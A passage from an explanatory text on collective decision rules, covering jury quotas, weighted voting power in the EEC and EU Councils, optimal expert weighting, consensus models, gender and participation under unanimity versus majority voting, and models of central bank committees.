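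In other tasks, people chose between a safe lottery and a risky one. Neither choice was demonstrably right, but a person's choices could be consistent or inconsistent with each other. Discussion had little effect on these choices, but voting could make them less consistent. Suppose two choices are related so that a consistent person picks the safe lottery both times or the risky one both times. If 30 percent of people always pick safe, 30 percent always pick risky and 40 percent switch from safe to risky, then 60 percent of people are consistent. But random groups of three that take a majority vote on each choice separately will switch 57 percent of the time.

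Voting and talk had stronger and more frequent effects under unanimity than under majority voting, although the groups that had to be unanimous didn't take significantly longer.

### Real and mock juries

Juries are the most thoroughly studied groups that talk before they vote. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries, eleven of which compared unanimity with lower quotas, usually two-thirds or five-sixths. Juries that didn't have to be unanimous generally took less time, held fewer polls and failed to reach a verdict less often. They tended to stop talking once they had enough votes. Jurors who had to be unanimous were more satisfied and more confident that the verdict was right. In a 1977 experiment by Charlan Nemeth, mock juries that had to be unanimous also had more conflict and more changes of opinion.

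Several other studies found that the quota had little or no effect, though many of them had small samples, tight time limits or cases in which nearly every jury reached the same verdict. Devine and colleagues conclude that the effects are real but small, and may appear only when the evidence is neither very strong nor very weak.

In the 1950s and 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 American trials and found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90 percent of the time. Discussion may still affect the verdict, because some juries talk at length before they first vote. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington reported in *Inside the Jury* (1983) that 35 percent of their mock juries did so, while 28 percent voted as soon as they entered the room and the rest mixed the two approaches.

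Experiments with mock juries avoid this problem by recording opinions before anyone speaks. Devine and colleagues combined the results for six-person juries, which used various quotas.

| Jurors favouring guilty and not guilty at first | Juries that convicted | Juries that acquitted | Hung juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 and 2 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 and 3 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
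| 2 and 4 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1 and 5 | 1% | 92% | 7% |

Discussion in these juries favoured the defendant. Four jurors who favoured acquittal got their verdict far more often than four who favoured conviction, and evenly divided juries seldom convicted. Real juries may be less lenient. Of the ten in Kalven and Zeisel's study that split evenly on the first ballot, half convicted. In a later study of 24 such juries, 71 percent convicted.

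How a jury organises its discussion can matter as much as the quota. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori gave six-person mock juries a capital case in which four members initially disagreed with the other two. Juries that discussed it together usually chose the death penalty. Others first split into two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, so they outnumbered the third person there. None of these juries chose the death penalty, and most could not reach a verdict.

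In the United States, a jury must now be unanimous to convict anyone of a serious crime, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) ended the exceptions in Louisiana and Oregon. Hung juries are nevertheless fairly rare. The National Center for State Courts' *A Profile of Hung Juries* counts about 1,600 among 33,000 jury trials, roughly one in twenty. That is far below the rates in the table, probably in part because many mock juries have only half an hour to agree. According to *Why Do Juries Hang*, real juries are more likely to hang when jurors find the evidence close or doubt that the law is fair, and sharing evidence cannot settle doubts about the law.

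## Unequal influence among members

Jurors have one vote each, but some groups give certain members more votes. Shareholders usually vote in proportion to their shares. In the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, large countries had more votes than small ones. A member's number of votes can be a poor guide to its influence.

### Votes and voting power

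From 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries in favour held exactly 11 votes. But the others all had an even number of votes, so they could reach 10 or 12 but never 11. The Council would have made the same decisions if Luxembourg had had no vote at all.

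*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) credits Lionel Penrose with the first proper measure of voting power, in 1946. Penrose asked how likely a member is to be pivotal, meaning that their vote decides the outcome, if all the others vote yes or no at random. For each country, the other five could vote in 32 ways. France was pivotal in the 10 where those in favour held between 8 and 11 votes, and Belgium in the 6 where they held 10 or 11.

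The American jurist John Banzhaf arrived at the same idea independently in 1965. The Banzhaf index is a member's probability of being pivotal divided by the sum of these probabilities for all members, so the indices add up to 100 percent.

| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Pivotal, out of 32 ways | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
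| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

A member's influence depends on the quota, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass, as well as on the member's own votes. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) gives the example of a committee whose three members have four, two and one votes. Their Banzhaf indices, which measure voting power, change each time the quota rises by one vote.

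| Quota | Member with 4 votes | Member with 2 votes | Member with 1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The index can be used to compare members under one rule, but not to compare two rules. Three people with one vote each have an index of 33 percent under both majority voting and unanimity, even though each is pivotal half the time under majority voting and only a quarter of the time under unanimity. Rae's measure of how often members get their way equals 50 percent plus half the probability of being pivotal. By this measure, France would have agreed with 65.6 percent of decisions and Luxembourg with 50 percent, the same as someone without a vote.

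According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), the rule above applied only to proposals from the Commission, the EEC's executive. In weighted votes on other matters, at least four of the six countries also had to agree, so Luxembourg could decide the outcome when only the three large countries were in favour. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965.

Luxembourg had close ties with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had settled their position by majority and then cast their five votes together, Luxembourg would have been pivotal 3/16 of the time, as often as Belgium, whose power would have stayed the same. As Felsenthal and Machover explain, Penrose's measure covers only the power that comes from the voting rule. A country's actual influence also depends on its diplomacy and on how much it cares about the issue.

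### How many votes should a large country have?

Penrose wanted citizens of large and small countries to have the same influence on an international council. A citizen's influence is the probability of swinging the national vote multiplied by the probability that the country then swings the council. If a country's N citizens vote independently and at random, the first probability is about

√(2 / (πN)).

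A voter's chance of being pivotal is one in 1,250 in a country of one million voters and one in 12,500 in a country of 100 million. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, but each is pivotal one-tenth as often, so it needs ten times as much power in the council to give its voters equal influence. In general, a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

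*Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) describes a plan by Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski to give each country in the EU Council a voting weight equal to the square root of its population. They would set the quota so that each country's power closely matches its weight. With the present 27 members, their formula puts the quota at about 62 percent of the total weight.

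According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, most EU laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. At least four states must oppose a law to block it, and abstentions count as opposition. As in 1958, the Council requires the support of more states, now 20, when a proposal doesn't come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief.

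Petróczy and Csató measure power under this rule with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the probability that a particular state completes the required majority when the states join the yes side one by one in random order. The last column of the table shows what the square-root rule would give each country.

| Country | Share of population | Share of power now | Square-root share |
|---|---|---|---|
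| Germany | 18.6% | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| Poland | 8.4% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Netherlands | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Belgium | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.14% | 0.85% | 0.87% |

By Penrose's standard, Germany has far too much power and medium-sized countries have too little. The comparison is rough because his rule uses his own measure of power, not the Shapley–Shubik index. But Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, also found that the present system was far from the square-root ideal and changing the quota couldn't fix it.

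However, the square-root rule depends on citizens voting independently, as if they were tossing coins. Suppose instead that support for a proposal within a country of N citizens is equally likely to be any percentage from 0 to 100. The number of yes votes among the other citizens is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to N − 1, so the chance of an exact tie is one in N. A citizen of a country with a hundred times the population is therefore one-hundredth as likely to cast the deciding vote, and giving citizens equal influence requires each country's voting power to be proportional to its population. Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, uses examples like this to show that the square-root rule is fragile.

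Petróczy and Csató favour giving countries power in proportion to population because people in the same country tend to have similar views. By that standard, Germany has slightly too little power and Luxembourg six times too much. The present rule gives 20 states, with only a quarter of the EU's people, more power than their share of the population.

Changing the rule to help one group of states can also make it harder to pass proposals. A Franco-German working group suggested in 2023 that the Council require 60 percent of states and 60 percent of the population. This would shift power to the small states. If every state voted at random, it would also reduce the share of proposals that pass from 13.2 percent under the current rule to 8.4 percent.

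### The most accurate weights

Equal influence isn't the goal when members all want the right answer. In that case, the group should give more weight to those who are more likely to be right. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, and separately Shapley and Grofman, worked out how much more. If a member is right with probability p, the most accurate weight is

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

The formula assumes that members' errors are independent and that the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Under these assumptions, a yes from someone who is right 80 percent of the time multiplies the odds in favour of yes by four (0.8/0.2), and a no divides them by four. For someone who is right 60 percent of the time, the factor is 1.5. The weights are the logarithms of these factors, so the group can add them up on each side instead of multiplying.

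In the earlier group with one member at 80 percent and four at 60 percent, the best member has a weight of 1.39 and the others 0.41 each (using natural logarithms). Three of the weaker members have a combined weight of 1.22, less than the best member's, but all four have 1.62. As with the leader who consulted the others, the group should therefore overrule its best member only when all four disagree, which raises accuracy from 80 to 80.5 percent.

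The gain can be larger when a group has more than one strong member. Shapley and Grofman return to the group in which two members are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. Under the best weights, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The group is right 92.7 percent of the time, more often than either strong member alone.

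The weights needn't be exact. Weights of 32, 20, 18, 16 and 15 for the five members always lead to the same decision as the exact weights, even though the two strong members are equally good and get 32 and 20. As in the Council, weights affect the decision only by determining which combinations of members can win.

The best weight for a member's vote depends only on that member's accuracy, but the member's influence also depends on how accurate the others are. Suppose three members are right 70, 60 and 55 percent of the time. The first outweighs the other two together, so the group should always follow that person. If the third member improves to 65 percent, the best rule becomes an ordinary majority vote, which gives the second member as much power as anyone else even though that member is no more accurate than before.

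Shared sources of information can make these weights misleading. For example, three members might each be right 70 percent of the time but always agree because they rely on the same consultant. Their combined weight of 2.54 would defeat an independent member who is right 80 percent of the time and has a weight of 1.39. But the three are passing on one opinion, which deserves a weight of only 0.85. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating such a bloc as one member, weighted by the accuracy of the bloc as a whole.

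### When a group misjudges its members

Groups seldom know exactly how accurate their members are. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) calculates what happens when an imperfect judge decides how much each expert's vote counts. In its example, five experts are right 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 percent of the time. The best rule is to follow the most accurate expert, which gives 90 percent accuracy, while an equal vote gives 82 percent.

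The judge rates the experts by how often they agree with the judge's own answers, which are right only 60 percent of the time. This makes the experts look much weaker than they are, and the strongest seems to be right just 58 percent of the time. The group is still right 89.8 percent of the time under the judge's weights, because the judge has put the experts in the right order, with roughly the right gaps between them.

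Picking the wrong expert does much more harm. Suppose the group with one member at 80 percent and four at 60 percent mistakes one of the weaker members for the strong one and sets the weights accordingly. It will be right only 66.1 percent of the time, nine percentage points below an equal vote. Correct weights add only about five points, so weighting improves accuracy only if the group identifies its best member at least 63 percent of the time. The ten-question test described earlier did so 61 percent of the time, so an equal vote would be slightly better.

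Short track records cause another problem. Someone who has answered three out of three questions correctly appears to be right 100 percent of the time, so the formula gives that person infinite weight, enough to overrule everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study a safer rule for short records, which weights each member by how far his or her score exceeds 50 percent. However, this rule can't take full advantage of one outstanding member.

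The group can also start with an assumption about how members' abilities are distributed. If it assumes that every level of ability is equally likely, it should estimate the accuracy of a member with three right answers out of three at 80 percent, not 100 percent. The original formula works well when members have long records.

In very large groups, rough voting weights may be enough. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that weights that follow ability with some random error can correct for almost any pattern of incompetence among the voters. Small committees can't rely on this, because one badly misplaced weight may decide the outcome. If members are about equally able, weighting their votes gains little.

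### The weights behind a consensus

Some members also have more influence than others in groups that never vote. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how this can happen. Each member starts with an estimate, then repeatedly replaces it with an average of everyone's current estimates, weighted by how much that member trusts each person, including themselves.

Suppose three members initially estimate the cost of a project at £100,000, £60,000 and £40,000. Member 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on his own estimate and 0.1 on each of the others. Members 2 and 3 each put 0.5 on their own estimate and 0.5 on member 1's.

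| Round | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 87 | 85 | 80 |
| 3 | 86.1 | 86 | 83.5 |
| Eventually | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

The group reaches full agreement at 85.7, far above the average initial estimate of 66.7. The members' shares of influence on the result are the ones that another round of averaging leaves unchanged. Member 2's share must equal 0.1 of member 1's share plus half of member 2's own, so it is one-fifth of member 1's, as is member 3's. The shares are therefore 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, which gives (5 × 100 + 60 + 40) / 7 = 85.7.

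Member 1 gets his way partly because the others defer to him. If members 2 and 3 each put 0.8 on their own estimate and 0.2 on his, his share of the influence falls to one-half and the group settles on 75. If he never changes his mind, the group eventually agrees on 100, as long as the others give his estimate any weight.

Giving member 1 a large share helps if he is much better informed. If the three estimates have independent errors, shares of 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7 are ideal when his typical error is a little under half the size of the others'. If all three are equally accurate, those shares make the group's typical error 29 percent larger than a plain average would. People may also defer to someone because of status, gender or a confident manner, and an observer can't tell why from the final agreement.

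Members in the model don't ask where an opinion came from, which is an important part of real discussion. After the first round, member 2's estimate of 80 is already half based on member 1's original figure, but member 1 still treats it as a separate opinion. People who explain their reasons can avoid some of this double counting.

### Confidence as a weight

When people disagree, they often give more weight to whoever sounds more certain. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues studied this in 2010 by having pairs of people judge differences in visual contrast between two brief displays. Each person first decided privately. If the two disagreed, they talked and made a joint decision.

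*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* recounts that pairs did better than their better member when both partners were about equally good at seeing the differences they were judging, but not when one was much less sensitive to them. Bahrami and colleagues explained both results by assuming that people share only their confidence, meaning how strong a difference looked relative to the usual noise in their own perception. A partner who hears this can't tell whether a reliable observer had a faint impression or an unreliable one had a strong impression.

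If two partners with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ add up their confidence, the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. If each also knew how reliable the other was, the pair's sensitivity could be as high as √(s₁² + s₂²). In the table, the better partner's sensitivity is 1.

| Weaker partner | Pair that shares confidence | Pair that also knows each other's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
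| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Confidence is an almost perfect guide when the partners have similar sensitivity, meaning they are about equally good at telling the options apart. When the weaker partner's sensitivity is less than about 0.41 times the stronger's, the pair does worse than its better member would alone, because the weaker partner's confidence counts for too much.

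A later study of 34 pairs, *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, also found that pairs did better than their more sensitive member. The gain was 13 percent among younger adolescents and 25 percent among older ones, though the difference between the age groups could be due to chance. The less sensitive member was on average about 70 percent as sensitive as the other in the younger group and 76 percent in the older one, for which the formula predicts gains of 20 and 24 percent. The study is less informative about very unequal pairs, in which sharing confidence is expected to do harm.

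### Treating unequal partners as equals

Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) used a similar task with pairs in Denmark, Iran and China to see how much weight people gave their partner's opinion. The better member of a pair gave the other's opinion too much weight and the worse member gave it too little, as if they were about equally good. This "equality bias" persisted when participants could see a running score for each of them, when their abilities were very different, and when they could earn money by weighting opinions correctly.

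Participants could see the scores, so not knowing who was better can't fully explain the bias. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may want to avoid conflict or share responsibility for difficult decisions. Members of small groups also tend to match one another's level of confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to notice. As a result, a poor judge's opinion can make the whole group's decisions worse.

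Making people less willing to listen to each other doesn't solve the problem. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes an earlier study in which testosterone made both members of a pair rely more on their own judgment. This was appropriate for the better member but not for the worse one, and the pairs' joint decisions became less accurate.

In the oxytocin study, the researchers expected the hormone to make both partners less self-centred and their decisions worse, but they found no such harm. Between 49 and 60 minutes after the dose, the better member of a pair followed the worse one less often, and the worse member followed the better one more often. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

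## How the make-up of the group interacts with the rule

Two partners can often settle a disagreement by talking it through. Full agreement becomes much harder to reach as a group grows, but majority voting still works well in large groups.

### Size

Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all n members accept it is 0.9ⁿ.

| Members | Everyone accepts | At most one refuses | More than half accept |
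|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 12 | 28% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% | Almost 100% |

If a group replaced each failed proposal with a new one that had the same chance of passing, it would need an average of 1.7 proposals with five members, 3.5 with twelve and 8.2 with twenty. A consensus procedure should do better, because members revise a proposal to meet objections. But for a group of twenty to agree as often as a group of five, each member's probability of accepting has to rise from 90 to 97.4 percent. The revisions would have to win over about three-quarters of the people who would otherwise have refused.

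Members often object to the same proposals, which makes unanimity easier for large groups to reach. Suppose that everyone accepts the same half of all proposals, and that each member independently accepts any of the others with probability 0.8. The average acceptance rate is still 0.9, but full agreement now occurs 53 percent of the time with twelve members and 51 percent with twenty. A large group can therefore settle routine business by unanimity and still be almost unable to settle anything controversial.

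Bargaining experiments only partly fit this arithmetic, because Miller and Vanberg found that the extra delay caused by unanimity was no greater in large groups than in small ones.

When a question has a right answer and Condorcet's assumptions hold, majority voting becomes more accurate as the group grows, while unanimity blocks more and more right proposals. A club that gave each of its three founders a veto may need to require less than unanimity once it has nine members, or it can leave some decisions to smaller teams.

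### Lasting blocs

Members do well on average under majority voting if each of them is on the losing side about equally often. Suppose instead that the same three members of a five-person group disagree with the other two on every issue. The table shows how often members get their way, assuming that each side prefers the default outcome on half the issues.

| Rule | Each of the three | Each of the two | Average member |
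|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Leader drawn afresh each time | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Unanimity | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Majority voting still satisfies the most people overall, but the same two members lose every time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a few wins matter to people who would otherwise have none. If a member's satisfaction equals the square root of the share of decisions that go his or her way, each extra win adds less than the one before, and average satisfaction is 0.60 under majority voting, 0.71 under unanimity and 0.72 with a leader drawn at random.

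Few groups split the same way on everything. Let b be the share of issues on which the blocs oppose each other, and suppose members take sides by coin toss on the rest. On those other issues, each member gets his or her way 68.75 percent of the time under majority voting and 60 percent with a randomly drawn leader. The two members of the smaller bloc do equally well under both rules when

0.6875(1 − b) = 0.4b + 0.6(1 − b),

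which gives a b of about 18 percent. If the blocs clash more often than that, the two would rather draw a leader. The other three always do better under majority voting, so the two are unlikely to win a vote on changing the rule. It is easier to agree on protections for a minority before anyone knows who will belong to it.

Taking turns as leader is more predictable than drawing lots. In a group of five split three to two, a fixed rotation over five decisions gives the smaller bloc two turns, whereas random draws give it none about 8 percent of the time. But under rotation the larger bloc can delay an important question until one of its own members is in charge. The group can prevent this by fixing its agenda first and drawing the leader afterwards. The leader also needs the power to decide. If the leader can only make proposals that need majority approval, the larger bloc will reject anything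 it likes less than the default.

Rotation doesn't account for which issues matter most to the minority. One way to deal with this is to give every member five votes to spread over five decisions. If the two minority members put all ten of their votes on the issue they care about most, while the three majority members cast one vote each on every issue, the two win that issue by ten to three and lose the other four. The three have only 15 votes in total, so they can't outvote a block of ten on every issue.

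Requiring unanimity protects the smaller bloc from changes it dislikes, but it also lets either bloc stop changes the other wants, as in Goeree and Yariv's groups with differing interests.

### Skill and variety

A group looking for a right answer also has to decide whether to choose the most capable members or the most varied ones. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model in which randomly chosen problem-solvers could beat a team of the best individual performers. Each problem-solver had a few heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding a better solution. The usual explanation, given by Grim, Singer and colleagues in *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, is that the best performers tend to share heuristics and so add little to one another, while a random team has a wider range.

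Hong and Page's finding that variety can beat ability seems to have depended on the kind of problem they used, according to Grim and colleagues, although varied heuristics have also helped on a range of other problems. Researchers still disagree about exactly when variety beats ability.

Less accurate voters with independent errors can outperform more accurate voters who think alike, but only under a suitable quota. Suppose three experts are each right 80 percent of the time but always agree because they had the same training. As a group they are also right 80 percent of the time, whatever the quota. Five people with independent errors who are each right 70 percent of the time do better by majority vote, at 83.7 percent. Under unanimity, however, they would adopt a right proposal only 17 percent of the time.

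Variety can also make up for only a limited loss of skill. If the independent members are right only 60 percent of the time, a group needs 17 of them to be right more often than the three experts.

These calculations leave out discussion. Grim and colleagues simulated discussion in twelve-person juries. Each case has 100 pieces of evidence of varying strength, and each piece points at random to guilt or innocence. The right verdict is the one that the evidence as a whole favours. Every juror starts with 15 pieces and belongs to one of two subgroups. Both subgroups can draw on the same half of the evidence. From the other half, one subgroup has access only to the evidence of guilt and the other only to the evidence of innocence.

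At each step, a randomly chosen juror mentions one piece of evidence, and everyone who hadn't heard it takes it into account. The researchers recorded the verdict when more than half the jurors first agreed, when 80 percent did, and when all twelve did. They repeated this 10,000 times for each mix of the two subgroups.

Juries did best when the subgroups were equal in size. Unanimity gave more accurate verdicts than the lower quotas whatever the mix, and its advantage was largest in the evenly split juries. These juries will often start with six people on each side, so under majority voting the first juror to change sides can settle the verdict before the others have heard much, whereas under unanimity the jurors keep talking.

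Variety still helped a little when the subgroups knew different facts but neither had a one-sided picture, because jurors then repeated one another less. When the evidence of innocence far outweighed the evidence of guilt, juries in which only a quarter of the members had special access to the evidence of innocence did about as well as the best juries in the basic version.

Evenly split juries did better when the subgroups often failed to hear each other. If a juror had only a 10 percent chance of taking in what someone from the other subgroup said, unanimous juries were right 83.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.6 percent when everyone heard everything. Poor communication delayed agreement, which allowed more evidence to come out, and the average juror knew 45 pieces by the end instead of 36.

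The simulated jurors never lie, forget or refuse to change their minds, and they almost always reach a verdict. Requiring unanimity therefore just keeps them talking, and the only drawback is the extra time. A group could get much of the same benefit by setting a minimum discussion time and then taking a majority vote. The small effects in the studies that Devine and colleagues reviewed suggest that real juries gain less from unanimity than simulated ones.

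### Men and women under the two rules

In the simulation every juror is equally likely to speak, but in real groups some people talk much more than others. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* that the decision rule affects who talks more.

The researchers recruited 470 students and local residents in a small town on the American east coast and a city in the Mountain West, and formed 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned each group a decision rule and a number of women, from zero to five. Participants knew that they would later earn money from a task, but not what the task was. Each group first had to discuss how to share out its earnings and choose the "most just" principle, either by majority vote or unanimously. The options ranged from letting everyone keep what they earned to splitting everything equally, and included guaranteeing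 a minimum income. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot.

The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured how long each one spoke. If everyone had participated equally, each person would have taken 20 percent of the speaking time.

| Women in the group | Majority: average man | Majority: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
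|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

A lone woman had a much smaller share of the conversation under majority voting than under unanimity, but this pattern reversed in groups with four women. In those groups, the lone man talked far more than the average woman under unanimity and slightly less under majority voting, though the latter difference was small enough to be chance. Across all the mixed groups, each additional woman narrowed the gap between the average man's and the average woman's share of the conversation by about four percentage points under majority voting and widened it by about three under unanimity.

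Karpowitz and colleagues predicted that unanimity would protect anyone who is outnumbered, because it creates an expectation that everyone should have a say. They argue that this protection helps outnumbered women talk as much as the men, and helps outnumbered men talk more than the women, while majority voting favours whichever gender is in the majority. Contrary to the theory, women in groups of three women and two men still talked much less than the men under majority voting. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that this may be noise, or that women need a larger majority to overcome their disadvantage.

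People who talked more also tended to have more influence. After the discussion, each participant privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were outnumbered, a woman ranked first or tied for first in 13 percent of groups under majority voting and 25 percent under unanimity. Where women were in the majority, the figures were 73 and 53 percent. Speaking time accounted for about 59 percent of the combined effect of the rule and the number of women on the gap in influence between men and women.

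The gap in talking time showed the same pattern after the researchers accounted for two other possible causes, that women held different views about redistribution and that others had already made their points for them. They advise using unanimity when men outnumber women and majority voting when women are a large majority.

### Interruptions and decisions

The same recordings helped explain why women spoke less. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant classified interruptions as positive if they supported the speaker, and negative if they disagreed or changed the subject without acknowledging what the speaker had said. They estimate that under majority voting, about 70 percent of men's interruptions of a lone woman were negative, compared with less than 20 percent of their interruptions of women in groups with four women. Under unanimity, the number of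 women made no difference. The treatment of men didn't depend on the rule or the number of women.

Judging the tone of an interruption is difficult. When a second person coded a tenth of the interruptions, the two coders agreed 79 percent of the time on whether an interruption was negative. Mendelberg and her colleagues acknowledge that, after allowing for chance, this agreement is weaker than researchers usually want. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real pattern, so it is unlikely to have created one this large.

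The rule also affected what women talked about. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert counted references to children, families, the poor and the needy, which surveys suggest are higher priorities for women than for men. When women were outnumbered, 13 percent of them mentioned children under majority voting, compared with 46 percent under unanimity.

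Under majority voting, which lets the larger side decide, groups with more women than men also set a guaranteed minimum income $3,580 a year higher than groups with more men. Under unanimity, there was no significant difference. When women were outnumbered under majority voting, raising these topics seemed to backfire, because the more the women dwelt on them, the less generous the group was to the poor.

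All three papers use the same 94 groups, so the results on interruptions and incomes don't independently confirm the results on talking time. Each combination of rule and number of women had only six to ten groups. The researchers used one-sided tests for many results, which make it easier to find a significant difference in the direction they expected. They recruited only non-Hispanic white participants because they didn't have enough groups to also study race, and every group consisted of strangers discussing one political topic. Participants didn't know what would happen if they failed to agree. A known default would give some members a reason to hold out, which could change who dominates a group that must decide unanimously.

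### Later tests

Evidence from outside the laboratory fits the pattern but can't isolate the effect of the decision rule. In *Why women's numbers elevate women's influence, and when they do not*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Mattioli (2015) examined the minutes of American school boards, all of which decide by majority vote. On boards where a fifth of the members were women, women took only about 13 percent of the speaking turns. Their share became proportionate only when they made up about 70 percent of the board. In a separate set of civic discussion groups about race, whose organisers asked people to listen carefully and not dominate the conversation, women came closest to equal participation when few women were present. But those groups had no decision to make, so the decision rule alone can't account for how they differed from the school boards.

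A leader's gender can matter as much as the number of women in the group. *Strength in Numbers?* (Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) reports two field experiments with student teams that worked together for a semester. In five-person accounting teams, a lone woman received only about 55 percent of her proportional share of the votes for team spokesperson. In the second experiment, teams of six had either two or four women, and the researchers picked a leader at random halfway through the semester. Teammates then rated women's influence as close to parity in teams led by a woman, even when men outnumbered women, but not in teams led by a man.

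The student teams' leaders had only administrative duties, such as making sure that the team handed in its work. Participants' answers to questions about sexist attitudes stayed the same over the semester, so the teams changed how they treated women without changing what they believed. The researchers didn't vary the voting rule. In Blinder and Morgan's experiment, appointing a leader made no difference to how well the group performed, but the results from the student teams suggest that an appointment can change whose views the others take seriously.

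Requiring everyone's agreement doesn't guarantee equal participation either. *Who Does the Talking Here?* (Hardt, Mayer and Rincke, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,368 German students, in 342 online teams of four, solved business problems over an audio link. Members earned a bonus only if all four marked the correct answer, which works much like unanimity. In teams of two men and two women, the men spoke almost 70 percent more words than the women, or roughly 31 percent of the conversation for each man and 19 percent for each woman. Men with weaker school grades talked more than women with stronger ones, so the groups didn't hear most from their most capable members. This is consistent with the earlier findings, where unanimity helped women only when men outnumbered them. It also adds evidence on evenly balanced groups, which the earlier groups of five couldn't provide.

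The mix of men and women can also matter when nobody in the group knows it. In *Informed Empowerment in Committee Voting*, Ou and Sawler had anonymous committees of five vote on which of two options was correct. Members could first spend up to 100 units of their own money for a chance at a clue that was right 90 percent of the time. Women offered 50 units on average and men 21. Under majority vote, committees with three women chose correctly 80 percent of the time and committees with one woman 61 percent.

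Ou and Sawler then gave one member the power to veto a change from the default. In committees of four men and one woman, accuracy was 63 percent when a man held the veto, about the same as without one, and 87 percent when the woman held it. Women were more likely to have paid for a clue, and they used the veto more effectively. The study had only eight committees of each kind, all from one American university, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the mechanism doesn't depend on gender. A veto improves a common-interest decision only if its holder has made the effort to learn the facts.

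## Four protocols tested on central bank decisions

Unlike a laboratory committee, the committee that sets a country's interest rate meets for years. It repeatedly chooses a single number, the public knows who its members are, and the current rate stays in place if they don't agree on a new one. Maier, in *How Central Banks Take Decisions*, counts more than 80 central banks that use such a committee. Formally, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England decide by majority vote, while the Bank of Canada's Governing Council works by consensus. If formal rules determined how committees behave, interest rates should move differently at these banks.

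### Four models of one committee

In *Monetary Policy by Committee*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010) compared four models. Under simple majority, the committee adopts the median member's preferred interest rate. Under a dictatorial chair, it adopts the chair's preferred rate. A chair who sets the agenda proposes a rate that the others can only accept or reject, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model of budgets. Under consensus, a change needs more votes than a bare majority. Members first decide by majority whether to consider raising or cutting the rate, then vote on successive tiny changes in that direction until one fails to get the required votes.

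Suppose five members prefer rates of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 percent. The chair prefers 3.5 percent, and consensus requires four votes. The table shows the rate each model predicts.

| Current rate | Simple majority | Chair dictates | Chair sets agenda | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 2.75% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.25% | 2.75% |
| 3.25% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| 4% | 3% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

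The current rate has no effect on the outcome in the first two models. Masciandaro (2017) points out in *The psychology of monetary policy inertia* that such a committee looks just like a central bank run by one person. In the other two models, the committee leaves the rate alone if it is within a range of inaction. Here this range runs from 3 to 3.5 percent when the chair sets the agenda and from 2.5 to 3.5 percent under consensus. As with the budgets earlier, a higher quota widens the consensus range.

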